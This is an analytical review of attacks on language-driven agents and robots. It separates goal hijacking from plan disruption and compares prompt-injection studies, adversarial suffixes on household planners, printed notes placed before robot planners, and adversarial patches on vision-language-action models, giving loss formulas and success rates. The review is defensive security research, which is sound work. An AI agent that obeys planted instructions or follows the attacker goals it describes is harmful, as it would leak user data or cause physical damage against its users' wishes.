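# Goal Hijacking and Plan Disruption: Two Kinds of Attack on Language-Driven Agents

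## What separates hijacking an agent from disrupting it

A language-driven agent uses a language model, or a model that handles both text and images, to choose actions that will complete a user's task. The actions may be tool calls, such as searching a mailbox or sending an email, or the movements of a robot. An outsider who can feed text, sound or pictures to the agent can attack it with either of two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker wants the agent to carry out an action or pursue a goal that the attacker has chosen. In plan disruption, the attacker wants the agent to fail at the task, stall or waste effort, and does not care what it does instead.

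An assistant that emails the company accounts to a stranger has clearly been hijacked, and a robot that stands motionless in a corridor has clearly been disrupted. But many attacks do both, some hijacked agents still complete the user's task, and researchers count "success" in different ways, so the two terms need precise definitions.

### From a request to an action

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on large AI models, describes the agent as a loop. The agent takes in the user's request, whatever it holds in memory or has retrieved, and the current observation, meaning camera images, sound and other sensor readings. From these it estimates the state of the world, reasons about it, draws up a plan, and converts the plan into an action it can execute. The action changes the robot and then its surroundings,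 the sensors take a new observation, and the loop starts again. Some robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, so there may be no written plan to inspect.

Software agents run the same loop but act through tools instead of a body. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to send the quarterly report to her supervisor. The model has to find the file, look up the supervisor's address, attach the report to a message and send it. After each step, the tool's output is added to the text that the model reads before it picks the next step. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that usually nothing in that text marks how far the model should trust it. In principle, the developer outranks the company that deploys the agent, the company outranks the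 user, and the user outranks anything the agent comes across in its environment. In practice, most agents give a retrieved document or web page far more authority than this ranking allows. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and regards it as the root cause of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads while working.

An outsider might reach the office assistant through a sentence in the report file, another email in the same mailbox, a web page, or the output of a third-party tool. With a robot, an attacker can also write on a sign or screen, speak near the microphone, put up a printed pattern, or interfere directly with the sensors. Liu and colleagues usefully distinguish misplaced authority from corrupted perception. If the camera reads a planted sign correctly and the robot obeys it, the fault lies in giving the sign authority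 over the robot. If a printed pattern distorts what the model perceives, the observation itself is corrupt, and the remedy has to be more robust perception, because rules about whom to obey would not help.

The point of entry does not show whether an attack is hijacking or disruption. The same planted sign could send a delivery robot to the wrong building or make it wait at the kerb all afternoon. Liu and colleagues therefore record the attacker's objective separately from the point of entry.

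### Two yes-or-no tests

Goal hijacking succeeds whenever the agent carries out the attacker's goal, while plan disruption succeeds whenever the agent fails to complete the user's task. Both are judged on a single run, meaning one attempt by the agent at one task. Neither criterion depends on the other, so one run can count as both attacks or as neither.

The example of the report to the supervisor comes from *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), which classifies prompt injections. Suppose the attacker wants a copy of the report to reach an outside address. The table lists the four possible outcomes, and its last column shows how many of 100 invented runs end in each.

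| User's task completed? | Attacker's goal carried out? | Who gets the report | Which attack succeeded | Invented runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supervisor only | Neither | 35 |
| Yes | Yes | Supervisor and outsider | Hijacking only | 40 |
| No | Yes | Outsider only | Hijacking and disruption | 15 |
| No | No | Neither of them | Disruption only | 10 |

The 40 runs in which both people get the report are easy to overlook. The supervisor has the document, the user has no reason to complain, and nobody will notice the theft without checking what else the agent did. A check that the agent produced the right result will pass all of these runs, a limitation that Chang and colleagues state explicitly.

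In this example, the hijacking rate is 40 + 15 = 55% and the disruption rate is 15 + 10 = 25%, for a sum of 80%. If the planted instruction instead asks for the report to go to the outsider *rather than* the supervisor, no run can satisfy both the user and the attacker, so the "hijacking only" row must be empty. If 60 of 100 such runs send the report only to the outsider, 25 send it to nobody, and 15 proceed normally, the hijacking rate is 60%, the disruption rate is 85%, and the sum is 145%. In general, the two rates add up to 100%, minus the percentage of runs that escape both attacks, plus the percentage that suffer both. The sum is 100% only when those last two percentages happen to be equal, so one rate can't be calculated from the other.

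In practice, two defences can prevent hijacking equally well but differ in how often the agent completes the user's task. Chang and colleagues report the attacker's success and the user's success separately, following AgentDojo, an office-software benchmark that scores both. In one experiment, they tested several defences on 40 newly generated attack cases. A small text classifier called DeBERTa and a tool called PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, both limited the attacker's success rate to 7.5%. The agent still completed the user's task in 90% of cases with PromptArmor, but in only 40% with DeBERTa.

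There are some loose ends in how to apply the tests, and they matter when reading anybody's numbers.

- **Background failures.** Agents fail without any help from attackers. If the office assistant botches 20 runs in 100 on an ordinary day, a disruption rate of 25% is mostly background. A disruption figure means little without the benign utility, the share of unattacked runs in which the agent does its job.
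- **Waste.** An agent that delivers the report after six hours and an enormous bill has, strictly, completed the task. To catch an attack that wastes effort, the completion test needs a deadline or a spending limit written into it.
- **Plan or result.** Liu and colleagues define one attack success rate as the share of plans that satisfy the attacker's goal, and another as the share of final states that do. If 60 plans in 100 name the outside address and a mail filter blocks 20 of the messages, the attacker scores 60% on plans and 40% on results.

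One of the nine dimensions in the classification by Chang and colleagues, "original-task completion", sorts injections into task disrupting and task preserving. The label records what the attacker intended, and a separate column records what happened. They are kept separate because a weak model may fail at the user's task under an attack designed to go unnoticed, and scoring by results alone would class that attack as disruptive. The 15 runs in the table where only the outsider got the report are failures of this kind. The attacker wanted a copy without anyone noticing, but the supervisor may well ask about the missing report.

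Chang and colleagues labelled six publicly documented attacks on real products, and three were designed to leave the user's task intact. Six hand-picked cases can't show how common such task-preserving attacks are in general, but they do show that attackers, or at least security researchers acting as attackers, build them.

### When every hijack is also a disruption

Disruption seems like the easier attack, because an agent can fail in many ways but can do what the attacker wants in only a few. Part of this intuition can be proved.

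Suppose the attacker's goal is incompatible with the user's task, so that no run can satisfy both. Then every run in which the hijack succeeds is a run in which the user's task fails. The hijacked runs sit inside the failed runs, and a part cannot be larger than the whole:

hijacking rate ≤ disruption rate

This holds for any attack with such a goal, including the best one the attacker can find. An attacker who can divert the report in 60 runs out of 100 can disrupt at least 60 runs with the same attack, because a diverted run counts as disrupted wherever the report went. Disruption therefore cannot be harder than hijacking for the same attacker.

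The argument holds only when hijacking and disruption are measured with the same attacker, agent, tasks, access and budget. Extra conditions are fine if they apply equally. For example, if both attacks have to stay under a detector's threshold, the undetected hijacks are still a subset of the undetected failures. But the inequality may not hold between a hijacking rate from one study and a disruption rate from another. Both rates also have to be measured at the same point in the run. In the mail-filter case, an agent might adopt the attacker's plan, hit the filter, start again and send the report to the supervisor. That run is a hijack if judged by its plan but a success for the user if judged by its result, so mixing the two measures can break the inequality.

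The argument also counts all failures, not only those caused by the attack. Suppose an agent fails 30 runs in 100 with no attacker present. A diversion attack then succeeds in 20 runs, all of which happen to be runs the agent would have failed anyway. The hijacking rate is 20% and the disruption rate is 30%, as the inequality requires, yet the attack has caused no additional failures. "Cannot be harder" also allows for a tie, since the two rates are identical for an agent that always either does its job or obeys the attacker.

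If the two goals are compatible, the hijacking rate doesn't determine the disruption rate. The copying attack above scored 55% for hijacking and 25% for disruption, but 90% and 5% would also be possible. For example, an agent that keeps retrying until the supervisor confirms receipt could be very hard to stop even if it is very easy to copy from.

Whether two goals are compatible depends on what the user asked for. If she had said "send it to my supervisor and to nobody else", the copying attack would violate the request, and the containment argument would apply to it. Reading an unspoken "and do nothing I would object to" into every request would make the argument true but useless, because every hijack the user would mind would then be a disruption by definition. Chang and colleagues sensibly count a task as complete when the agent has fulfilled the requirements of the original task, which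 keeps the copying attack in the task-preserving category.

An attack can be both a hijack and a disruption when the attacker wants the agent to stop. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to halt before sending anything, and the office assistant halts. This is a hijack because the agent did what the attacker chose, and it is also a disruption because the supervisor has no report. Chang and colleagues allow for this, noting that disruption may itself be the attacker's goal. The two attacks are still distinct. An agent that emails the report to the wrong colleague has failed without stopping, which satisfies an attacker who wants any failure but not one who specifically wanted a halt. Similarly, when researchers use misleading images to make robots freeze, whether the result counts as hijacking or disruption depends on whether freezing was the goal or just one acceptable way to fail.

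### Where the terms come from

The distinction predates language-driven agents and goes back to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to agents, gives the standard formulas. Let g be the model, x the original input, o its correct label and δ the alteration, which the attacker keeps as small as possible. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, so that g(x + δ) ≠ o. A targeted attack succeeds only if g(x + δ) = t, where t is a label the attacker chose in advance.

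Every successful targeted attack on a classifier is also a successful untargeted one. With a thousand possible labels, an untargeted attacker accepts any of the 999 wrong ones, while a targeted attacker accepts only one of them. A classifier gives one answer, so a wrong label always replaces the right one, and the attacker's goal is always incompatible with the user's. An agent takes many actions in a run and can include the attacker's along with the user's. This difference seems to be the main reason the terms "targeted" and "untargeted" mislead people who apply them to agents.

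Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, extended the distinction to systems that act over time. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked agents playing five Atari games by altering the screen images they received. Their "strategically-timed attack" is designed to lower the agent's score by interfering only when the agent strongly prefers one move over another, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle. It interfered in about a quarter of the time steps and cut the score as much as interfering in all of them. Their "enchanting attack" is meant to lure the agent to a particular game state. It is more complex because it needs a model that predicts future screens, a planner that searches for a sequence of moves leading to that state, and a new alteration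 at every step to make the agent play the next move.

Lin and colleagues call luring "more challenging", and their results are consistent with that description. Luring succeeded more than 70% of the time over horizons shorter than 40 steps in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where randomly appearing enemies made the future hard to predict. But the experiment does not measure a gap in difficulty, because it reports luring as a percentage of successful trials and the other attack as points lost, and the two attacks had different budgets for alterations. The target states were also picked at random, so the agent did not necessarily lose points by reaching one, and the attacker's and agent's goals may often have been compatible in the sense used above.

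An attack is targeted only with respect to something, such as a single step or the whole game. Each time the score-lowering attack strikes, it pushes the agent towards one specific move, the one the agent ranks lowest. The attack is therefore targeted with respect to that step but untargeted with respect to the whole game.

A year later, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security in deep reinforcement learning, described an attack that does more than steer an agent to a single destination. By altering what the agent observes, the attacker makes an agent trained on one reward act to maximise any reward the attacker chooses. The attacker needs white-box access, which means being able to read the model's internals, and must be able to intercept the agent's observations.

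The term "goal hijacking" came into use with language models. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) used it narrowly, to mean making an application built on GPT-3 print a string chosen by the attacker. The attacker was the application's own user, and the application had no tools or plans to hijack. Across 35 application prompts, the attack succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts in their main test. The models they tested are long out of date, so the figure is only of historical interest.

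Later writers stretched the term to cover any change of task. According to *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment (ALKALI)* (2025), goal hijacking occurs when a malicious input makes a model carry out a goal other than the intended one and follow the planted instructions in place of its own. Gan and colleagues likewise describe the model as pursuing the attacker's outcome "instead of the original goal". Read literally, both definitions require the new goal to replace the original, so they exclude an agent that sends the report to both the supervisor and the outsider. A definition of hijacking should cover that case. A better one would depend only on whether the attacker's goal was met.

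### Integrity, availability and the surveys

Computer security roughly captures this contrast with the terms "integrity" and "availability." The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the adversary. An availability breakdown is interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. The taxonomy also includes privacy compromise as a separate category. NIST words these definitions for predictive models such as classifiers, but its taxonomy also covers prompt injection and agents, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies.

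Hijacking is mostly an attack on integrity, and denial of service is an attack on availability. Plan disruption has features of both. An agent that promptly sends the report to the wrong colleague is available in the ordinary sense, but the user's task has still failed. The copying attack is also hard to classify, because it is a hijack whose purpose is to breach confidentiality. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "integrity attack" alone whether the user's task was still completed.

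Recent surveys sort attacks by these goals. In a review of 116 papers, Chu classifies attackers by whether they target confidentiality, integrity or availability, and finds that integrity is the dominant target at all seven layers of an agent system. Availability is among the main goals at only one layer, where the agent uses its tools. Chu's explanation is that agents are seldom the primary targets of denial-of-service attacks. One person did all the sorting into layers, so the finer details may be unreliable. Gan and colleagues use broader categories and group adversarial examples and goal hijacking together under security and safety. They observed in 2024 that adversarial attacks that alter images were still mainly untargeted, meaning attackers could not use them to cause a specific misbehaviour.

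For robots, Liu and colleagues coded 58 attack records up to August 2026 and assigned 5 of them to the category "execution control and availability". The category describes the part of the system under attack, not the attack's effect, so the 5 records can't be read as a count of disruptions. It includes at least one attack that gradually bends a robot's movements off course, which is a matter of integrity, while an attack that enters through a spoken command or a sign and leaves the robot useless may be in another category. Liu and colleagues also warn that paper counts track academic attention, not danger. The imbalance may partly exist because a successful hijack makes a clean, striking demonstration, whereas a robot that fails at its task might have failed without an attack.

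## Household robot planners attacked with both goals

The fairest way to compare hijacking with disruption is to try both on the same agent. *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did roughly that with three language models acting as planners for a household robot. (This Liu did not write the survey of embodied agents discussed above.) None of the three models is current, so the attacks' success rates are weak evidence about today's robots. The comparison still matters because hijacking succeeded more often than disruption on two of the three planners, which seems to contradict the argument that disruption can't be the harder attack.

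### How the comparison worked

The study's dataset, EIRAD, starts from 100 images of rooms in AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors. An object detector listed the contents of each room, and GPT-3.5 used the lists to write plausible user requests. This produced 500 cases for untargeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any plan unrelated to the request. For another 500 cases, GPT-3.5 also wrote the attacker's target, a second instruction that used objects in the room but was unrelated to the user's request. Of these targets, 450 were harmless, such as opening a toaster, and 50 were harmful, such as breaking a mirror or cutting off someone's fingers.

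Two of the planners had extra training. TaPA is a version of the Llama language model tuned on 15,000 pairs of household instructions and plans. Otter handles images as well as text and was trained on 2.8 million examples of instructions and responses. The third planner, Llama-2-7b-chat, is a general chatbot with no special training in planning.

Both attacks add a short suffix to the user's request. A search program uses the model's internals to find promising changes to the suffix, tests them and keeps the best, for up to 500 rounds. The attacker therefore needs white-box access to the model and some way to tamper with the request. The targeted search tries to make the model more likely to produce text that carries out the target, while the untargeted search tries to make it less likely to produce the text it should. Liu, Chen and colleagues had noticed that successful targeted suffixes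 often contained words from the target, so they started the targeted searches with some of those words already in the suffix. They couldn't do this for the untargeted searches, which had no target.

To score an attack, the researchers split the model's plan into steps and used the text encoder of BLIP-2, an image-and-text model, to measure how close in meaning each step was to a reference instruction. A targeted attack succeeded if the best-matching step was close enough to the target. An untargeted attack succeeded if the plan was unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the average number of search rounds per successful attack in brackets.

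| Planner | Untargeted | Targeted, harmless | Targeted, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaPA | 100% (9) | 72% (84) | 22% (124) |
| Otter | 80% (67) | 95% (56) | 86% (120) |
| Llama-2-chat | 57% (104) | 97% (60) | 92% (127) |

On TaPA, disruption was easier than hijacking, as one would expect. Disruption always worked and took very little searching, while only 11 of the 50 harmful hijacks succeeded. On Llama-2-chat, hijacking was much easier than disruption.

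### Why the reversal doesn't make hijacking easier

The targets had nothing to do with the users' requests, so by the containment argument, a plan that swaps the user's task for the target should also count as a disruption. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the robot to pass something, the target concerns the toaster, and all three steps of the resulting plan are about toast. An attacker who only wanted to spoil Llama-2-chat's plans could pick any unrelated target, run the targeted attack, and probably succeed far more than 57% of the time. The 57% is the success rate of one disruption method, and it probably understates how easily the planner can be disrupted.

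This is an inference, since Liu, Chen and colleagues do not report how the hijacked plans would have done on the untargeted test. If it is right, the gap must come from the keyword head start, the search objective or the scoring.

The head start from the keywords doesn't explain the reversal on Llama-2-chat. The researchers also ran the targeted attacks with GCG, the existing search method they built on, which doesn't use the keywords. GCG hijacked Llama-2-chat in 97% of harmless cases and 82% of harmful ones, both far above the untargeted attack's 57%. On Otter, GCG succeeded in 81% of harmless cases and 64% of harmful ones, against 80% for the untargeted attack, so the keywords account for nearly all of the reversal there. They also helped a great deal on TaPA, where GCG's rates were only 32% and 2%.

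The search objective is a more plausible explanation for the Llama-2-chat result. A search that makes one particular text more likely has a specific target, whereas one that makes a text less likely can make progress when the model only rewords its answer. For example, a plan that begins "go to the refrigerator" instead of "walk to the fridge" moves the search towards its objective but still carries out the user's task.

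The scoring could also produce a gap by itself. Write s for the similarity score and τ for the pass mark. A targeted attack passes if

max over steps of s(step, target) > τ

If the untargeted test is the same rule turned around, which the paper implies but doesn't spell out, an untargeted attack passes only if

max over steps of s(step, request) ≤ τ

A plan counts as a hijack if any step matches the attacker's goal, and as a disruption only if every step is unrelated to the user's request. Suppose the user asks for a cup, the attacker wants the toaster opened, and the robot plans to open the toaster and then fetch the cup. This plan is a hijack but is rightly not counted as a disruption, since the user still gets the cup. However, a plan to deliver the cup to the wrong room isn't counted as a disruption either, because it still involves the cup, even though it fails the request. The untargeted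 column may therefore understate how often the plans would have failed the user.

The study also doesn't report a baseline for how often the three models wrote unrelated plans without an attack. This matters most for TaPA, whose average of nine rounds could mean either that the planner was fragile or that some of its plans were already failing the test.

### Whether a robot could carry out the plan

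Liu, Chen and colleagues asked people to judge whether a robot in the room shown could execute the plans that successful attacks produced. For untargeted attacks, the judges accepted 45–48% of the plans. For targeted attacks, they accepted 81–95% of the harmless plans and 72–84% of the harmful ones. The targeted plans were accepted more often because GPT-3.5 had written each target around objects in the room, whereas nothing in the untargeted search required the plan to fit the room.

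Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often an attack produced a wrong plan that a robot could follow, assuming the judged plans were typical of the successes. On TaPA, the estimate is 100% × 48% = 48% for untargeted attacks and 72% × 81% ≈ 58% for harmless targets, so disruption no longer ranks above harmless hijacking. On Llama-2-chat, the estimates are about 26% and 85%.

Executability is best treated as a separate measure of harm. A plan that can't be executed still fails the user, so it counts as a successful disruption, but it is more likely to leave the robot stuck than to make it do something dangerous. Executable plans aren't always dangerous either, since many of them only involved opening a toaster.

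*ADVEDM* (2025) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It compares attacks that subtly alter the images given to vision-language models, including a version of Otter. Some scramble the model's perception of the whole scene, while others add or remove a single object. When the models only had to describe a picture, the scrambling attacks made them wrong about the chosen object 74–85% of the time, and the narrow attacks did so 70–77% of the time. On a robot-arm task, where success meant a valid but wrong plan, the scrambling attacks succeeded about 12% of the time and the narrow ones 64–69%. A scrambled scene no longer matched the instructions, so the models tended to return error messages. This scoring rule favours the narrow attacks because it counts error messages as failed attacks, even though they also disrupt the robot arm.

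### Tests on newer planners

Most later studies pursue only one of the two goals. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an EIRAD-style suffix, with targeted goals only, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus. They counted only tasks that the planner completes without interference, so that its ordinary failures would not affect the results. In AI2-THOR, the target appeared in the plan in 17% of cases with DeepSeek and about 7% with each of the other two. These rates are far below most of the 2024 figures, although the tasks and scoring differ. But in VoxPoser, a system for moving objects on a tabletop, the same kind of attack got the target into 58–76% of plans.

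Fewer than half of those VoxPoser plans achieved the attacker's goal when the simulator ran them. With DeepSeek, for example, the attack succeeded in 74% of plans but only 34% of final outcomes. The human judges in the EIRAD study may therefore have overestimated what a robot could do.

The same experiments give some indirect evidence about disruption. With DeepSeek in VoxPoser, the suffix changed the robot's sequence of actions more than Liu, Wang and colleagues' own attack did, but achieved the attacker's goal less often (34% against 42%). A large change in behaviour can therefore be useless to a hijacker. *SteerTrace* (2026) makes the same distinction between failure and control for models that output movements directly. The researchers also gave the planners harmless text that matched the attacks in length and style. With DeepSeek in ProgPrompt, a system that writes plans as short programs,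 harmless text matched to the suffix cut task completion from 45% to 19%, but it made no difference with GPT-5.6-luna. Some apparently successful disruption may therefore happen only because the planner handles irrelevant text badly.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) attacked planners that work from photographs by placing printed notes on a table where a robot was supposed to sort fruit into baskets. The planner did what the attacker intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. They don't report how often the attacks disrupted the user's task, but the rate must be at least this high, because each answer names one item and one basket and so can't satisfy both the user and the attacker. Attacks that accepted more outcomes weren't always more successful.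 A note that only ruled out the correct basket worked 67% of the time on average, while one that named a particular wrong basket and posed as an operator's order worked 80% of the time.

At the other extreme, *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a purely untargeted attack. The attack obscures the vocabulary of a formal planning problem, which severely reduces models' ability to plan, and it transfers between models.

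Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, come closest to a direct comparison. Their planner, LLaMAR, ran on GPT-4o-mini in a simulated AI2-THOR kitchen, where the user wanted three food items put in the fridge. The attacker had no access to the model's internals and planted ordinary sentences in either the task description or the robot's observations. The attacker wanted the robot either to break two objects or to complete a four-step sequence that ended with a knife shut inside the microwave. Nagaraja and colleagues used the simulator's records to sort 80 single-robot runs into the same four outcomes used for the office assistant above.

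| User's task completed? | Attacker's goal achieved? | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 |
| No | Yes | 44 |
| No | No | 20 |

Hijacking succeeded in 54 of 80 runs (67.5%) and disruption in 64 of 80 (80%). The real gap is probably wider, because the hijacking figure must include partial hijacks. In the 30 runs with the four-step goal, the robot completed an average of 30% of the steps, so at most nine runs could be complete hijacks, yet 19 count as hijacked. By the same calculation, at most 31 of all 80 hijacking runs (39%) could be complete hijacks. However, the planner also failed in 3 of 10 runs with no attack, so a good part of the 80% disruption rate comes from failures that would have happened anyway.

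A longer goal made hijacking harder but barely changed disruption. Nagaraja and colleagues used three styles of planted text with both goals. The robot completed 60% of the attacker's actions with the two-action goal and 30% with the four-action one. The user's task failed in 25 of 30 runs with the short goal and 26 of 30 with the long one. This is the best evidence here that hijacking gets harder as the attacker asks for more, though it comes from one model in one kitchen, with five runs per condition.

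Another style of text was meant to redirect the food by claiming that the fridge was faulty and suggesting somewhere else to put it. The planner treated the claim as true but couldn't carry out the alternative. The attempted hijack therefore became a disruption, with neither goal achieved in 9 of 10 runs.

Whether a hijack also ruined the user's task depended partly on which objects the two goals shared. In a second task, the user wanted the robot to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge, and the attacker wanted the mug broken, along with other objects. The robot broke the mug before putting it away in 19 of 20 runs, and it never completed the user's task. With one style of planted text, it resumed the user's task after the hijack and put away the plate and the bowl in all five runs, but it could not finish.

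When the user's and attacker's goals did not conflict, the robot could achieve both, as it did in 10 of the first 80 runs. A monitor that checked only the fridge would have passed all 10. Teams of two or three robots achieved both goals in 13 of 30 attacked runs. In some of these, the planner assigned one robot to break things and kept another working on the groceries.

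## Printed patches that mislead robot arms

The household planners wrote their plans in words, so researchers could read a plan and judge whose goal it served. The vision-language-action models that now run many robot arms may output only movements. An attacker can mislead such a model by placing an adversarial patch in the camera's view. The patch is a picture, often printed, whose pattern a search program has tuned to make the model err. Unlike a sign, it has no message for people to read.

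Patches can make these arms fail almost every time. It is much less clear how much control they give the attacker over what the arm does, mainly because most studies count only failed tasks.

### Seven numbers and three ways to corrupt them

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA, a model that anyone can download. At every step, OpenVLA takes an image and the instruction and outputs seven values. Three set how far the robot's hand moves along the x, y and z axes, three set how far it rotates about those axes, and the last opens or closes the gripper.

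OpenVLA picks each value much as a language model picks its next word. It divides the range of each movement into 256 bins, assigns each bin a probability, and picks the most likely one. A decoder then turns the chosen bins back into a movement.

An action one bin away from the correct one is off by only about 0.007 on the model's scale, and the arm will probably still pick up the cup. An attack therefore has to produce large errors or errors that build up. Wang and colleagues wrote three objectives to produce such errors. Each is a loss, a number averaged over many images, and the search adjusts the patch to lower it. The attacker needs white-box access to the model.

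The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes the arm as far as possible from the correct movement. For each value i under attack, let eᵢ be whichever end of the range lies farther from the correct setting. Let ŷᵢ be the average of all the bins, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them when it sees the patch. The loss is

L(UADA) = average of Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − eᵢ)²

For example, if a value runs from −1 to 1 and the correct setting is 0.3, the far end is −1. If the model's prediction is centred on 0.3, the loss is 1.69. A patch that shifts the prediction to −0.5 reduces the loss to 0.25.

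The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) bends the direction of travel. Let d be the correct movement of the hand through space, made up of the three position values, and let d′ be the movement with the patch in view. The loss is

L(UPA) = average of [α · cos(d′, d) + β / ‖d′ − d‖]

The cosine is 1 when the two movements point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so lowering it turns the hand away from its goal. The second term shrinks as the gap between the two movements grows. The constants α and β set the balance between the two terms.

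The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) forces values that the attacker has chosen. If tᵢ is the attacker's setting for value i, and pᵢ(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gives it, the loss is

L(TMA) = average of −Σᵢ log pᵢ(tᵢ)

This reaches zero only when the model is certain of the attacker's settings.

UADA also has a target number at every step, but that number depends on what the arm should have done, so the attacker doesn't choose the outcome of the task. The score-lowering attack on Atari agents is likewise targeted at each step but untargeted over the whole task.

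### How often the arm failed

Wang and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of tabletop tasks. Each suite has ten tasks, and the arm tried each task 50 times, for 2,000 runs per patch. A run failed if the arm did not finish the task within a set number of steps.

They computed one set of patches from LIBERO data and another from BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recorded movements of real robots. The paper calls the second set "physical". The images used to compute those patches came from the real world, but all the failure rates in the table come from the simulator. The three attacks shown here act on the three position values.

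| Patch | Failures, patch made from simulator data | Failures, patch made from real-world data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA | 100% | 86.6% |

The attacks are hard to rank when the patches are made from simulator data, because even a crude baseline that only makes the correct bins less likely caused 99.5% of runs to fail. The attacks' failure rates differed more clearly when the patches were made from real-world data. Those patches faced a harder test because they had to work on versions of OpenVLA that the attacker had not used to compute them.

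TMA caused more failures than UPA in both columns. As with the household planners, this is probably because UPA is a weak disruption method, since UADA, the other disruption method, caused at least as many failures as TMA.

Wang and colleagues ran the physical trials on a UR10e arm with a single fixed webcam. Across 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, an attack with a UADA patch succeeded, meaning the arm failed its task, just over 43% of the time. They don't report the unpatched arm's failure rate alongside this figure, so the patch may not have caused all of those failures.

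### Why the targeted results don't show control

Wang and colleagues scored TMA by task failure, as they did the untargeted attacks, so the TMA figures are not hijacking rates. They also set the attacker's target to zero. The position values are changes in position, so a target of zero means no movement along that axis.

An arm that followed such a patch throughout would hold its hand in one place and fail the task. An arm that thrashed about, drifted away from the table or dropped the cup would also fail, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. The user's task and the attacker's target are incompatible here, so the containment argument applies, and the hijacking rate can be no higher than the failure rate. If the failure rate is 100%, the hijacking rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

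The failure rate can also understate the attacker's control. When TMA targeted only rotation about the x axis, the failure rate fell to 67.6% with simulator data and 58.6% with real-world data. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks don't need that rotation. A patch could therefore hold the value at zero for an entire run while the arm completed the user's task. That would be a hijack without a disruption, but the study would have recorded it as a failed attack.

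The paper offers some direct evidence of control. As the patch grew from 3% to 10% of the image, the model's movements came closer to the attacker's target. In plotted runs, the arm also moved a shorter distance along the attacked axis. Neither observation shows the share of steps or runs in which the arm made the movement the attacker chose.

### Measuring the attacker's movement

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this. Their attack, DURA, uses an image generator to turn an ordinary picture into a patch that still looks natural. The attacker chooses a target movement. DURA has a white-box version and a black-box version, whose search relies only on the movements that the model returns.

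Their "attack success rate" is again the share of runs in which the arm fails its task, so it has the same defect as the TMA scores. But they add a second measure, attack precision:

attack precision = average over runs of (steps that match the attacker's movement ÷ all steps)

On OpenVLA, attack precision averaged 82.0% with white-box access and 67.3% with black-box access, compared with 25.0% without a patch. The attack aimed to freeze the arm, and an arm working normally evidently holds still, or nearly so, in a quarter of its steps. If those steps still match the target under attack, the white-box patch made about 76% of the remaining steps match it, and the black-box patch about 56%.

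These are good signs of control, but two comparisons are missing. Han and colleagues conclude that the optimised pattern causes the freezing, and that inserting a patch alone does not. Yet their baseline for precision has no patch, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of inserting any patch. They also give no precision scores for rival attacks. An untargeted patch may leave the arm stuck for much of the time, which would match a target of standing still. A target such as "move forward" would be a stricter test, because a disrupted arm is less likely to do it by accident.

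For task failure, there is a comparison with a harmless patch, and it changes how the results can be interpreted. The table gives failure rates for OpenVLA in the simulator. TMA-NES is a version of TMA that Han and colleagues adapted to work without access to the model's internals.

| Patch | Failures, simulator data | Failures, real-world data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Harmless picture | 39.5% | 39.5% |
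| TMA-NES, black-box | 42.3% | 39.3% |
| DURA, black-box | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |

A harmless picture raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points, and TMA-NES, the adapted baseline, did almost no better. DURA's lead of about 40 points over TMA-NES is therefore less informative than its similar lead over the harmless picture. On a second model, π0-FAST, DURA made every run fail even with black-box access, compared with 20.8% of runs with the harmless picture.

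The most persuasive evidence comes from a real Franka arm that was supposed to put a slice of bread into a basket. When Han and colleagues brought a printed patch into view, the arm stopped. It resumed work when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. They also report making the arm move forward when it shouldn't have. Ordinary failure can't easily explain an effect that came and went with the patch during a single task, and the two different behaviours suggest that an attacker can control what the arm does. But they describe a demonstration and don't report the number of trials.

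A robot arm may not always recover as soon as the patch is removed. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) examines adversarial effects that persist in these models afterward.

### Freezing as the goal

*FreezeVLA* (2025), by Wang, Li and colleagues (a different Wang), aims only to make the robot freeze. It faintly alters the whole camera image instead of using a patch, changing no colour value by more than 4 levels out of 255. The attacker needs white-box access and a way to alter the image before the model receives it, which is much more demanding than leaving a printed card on a table.

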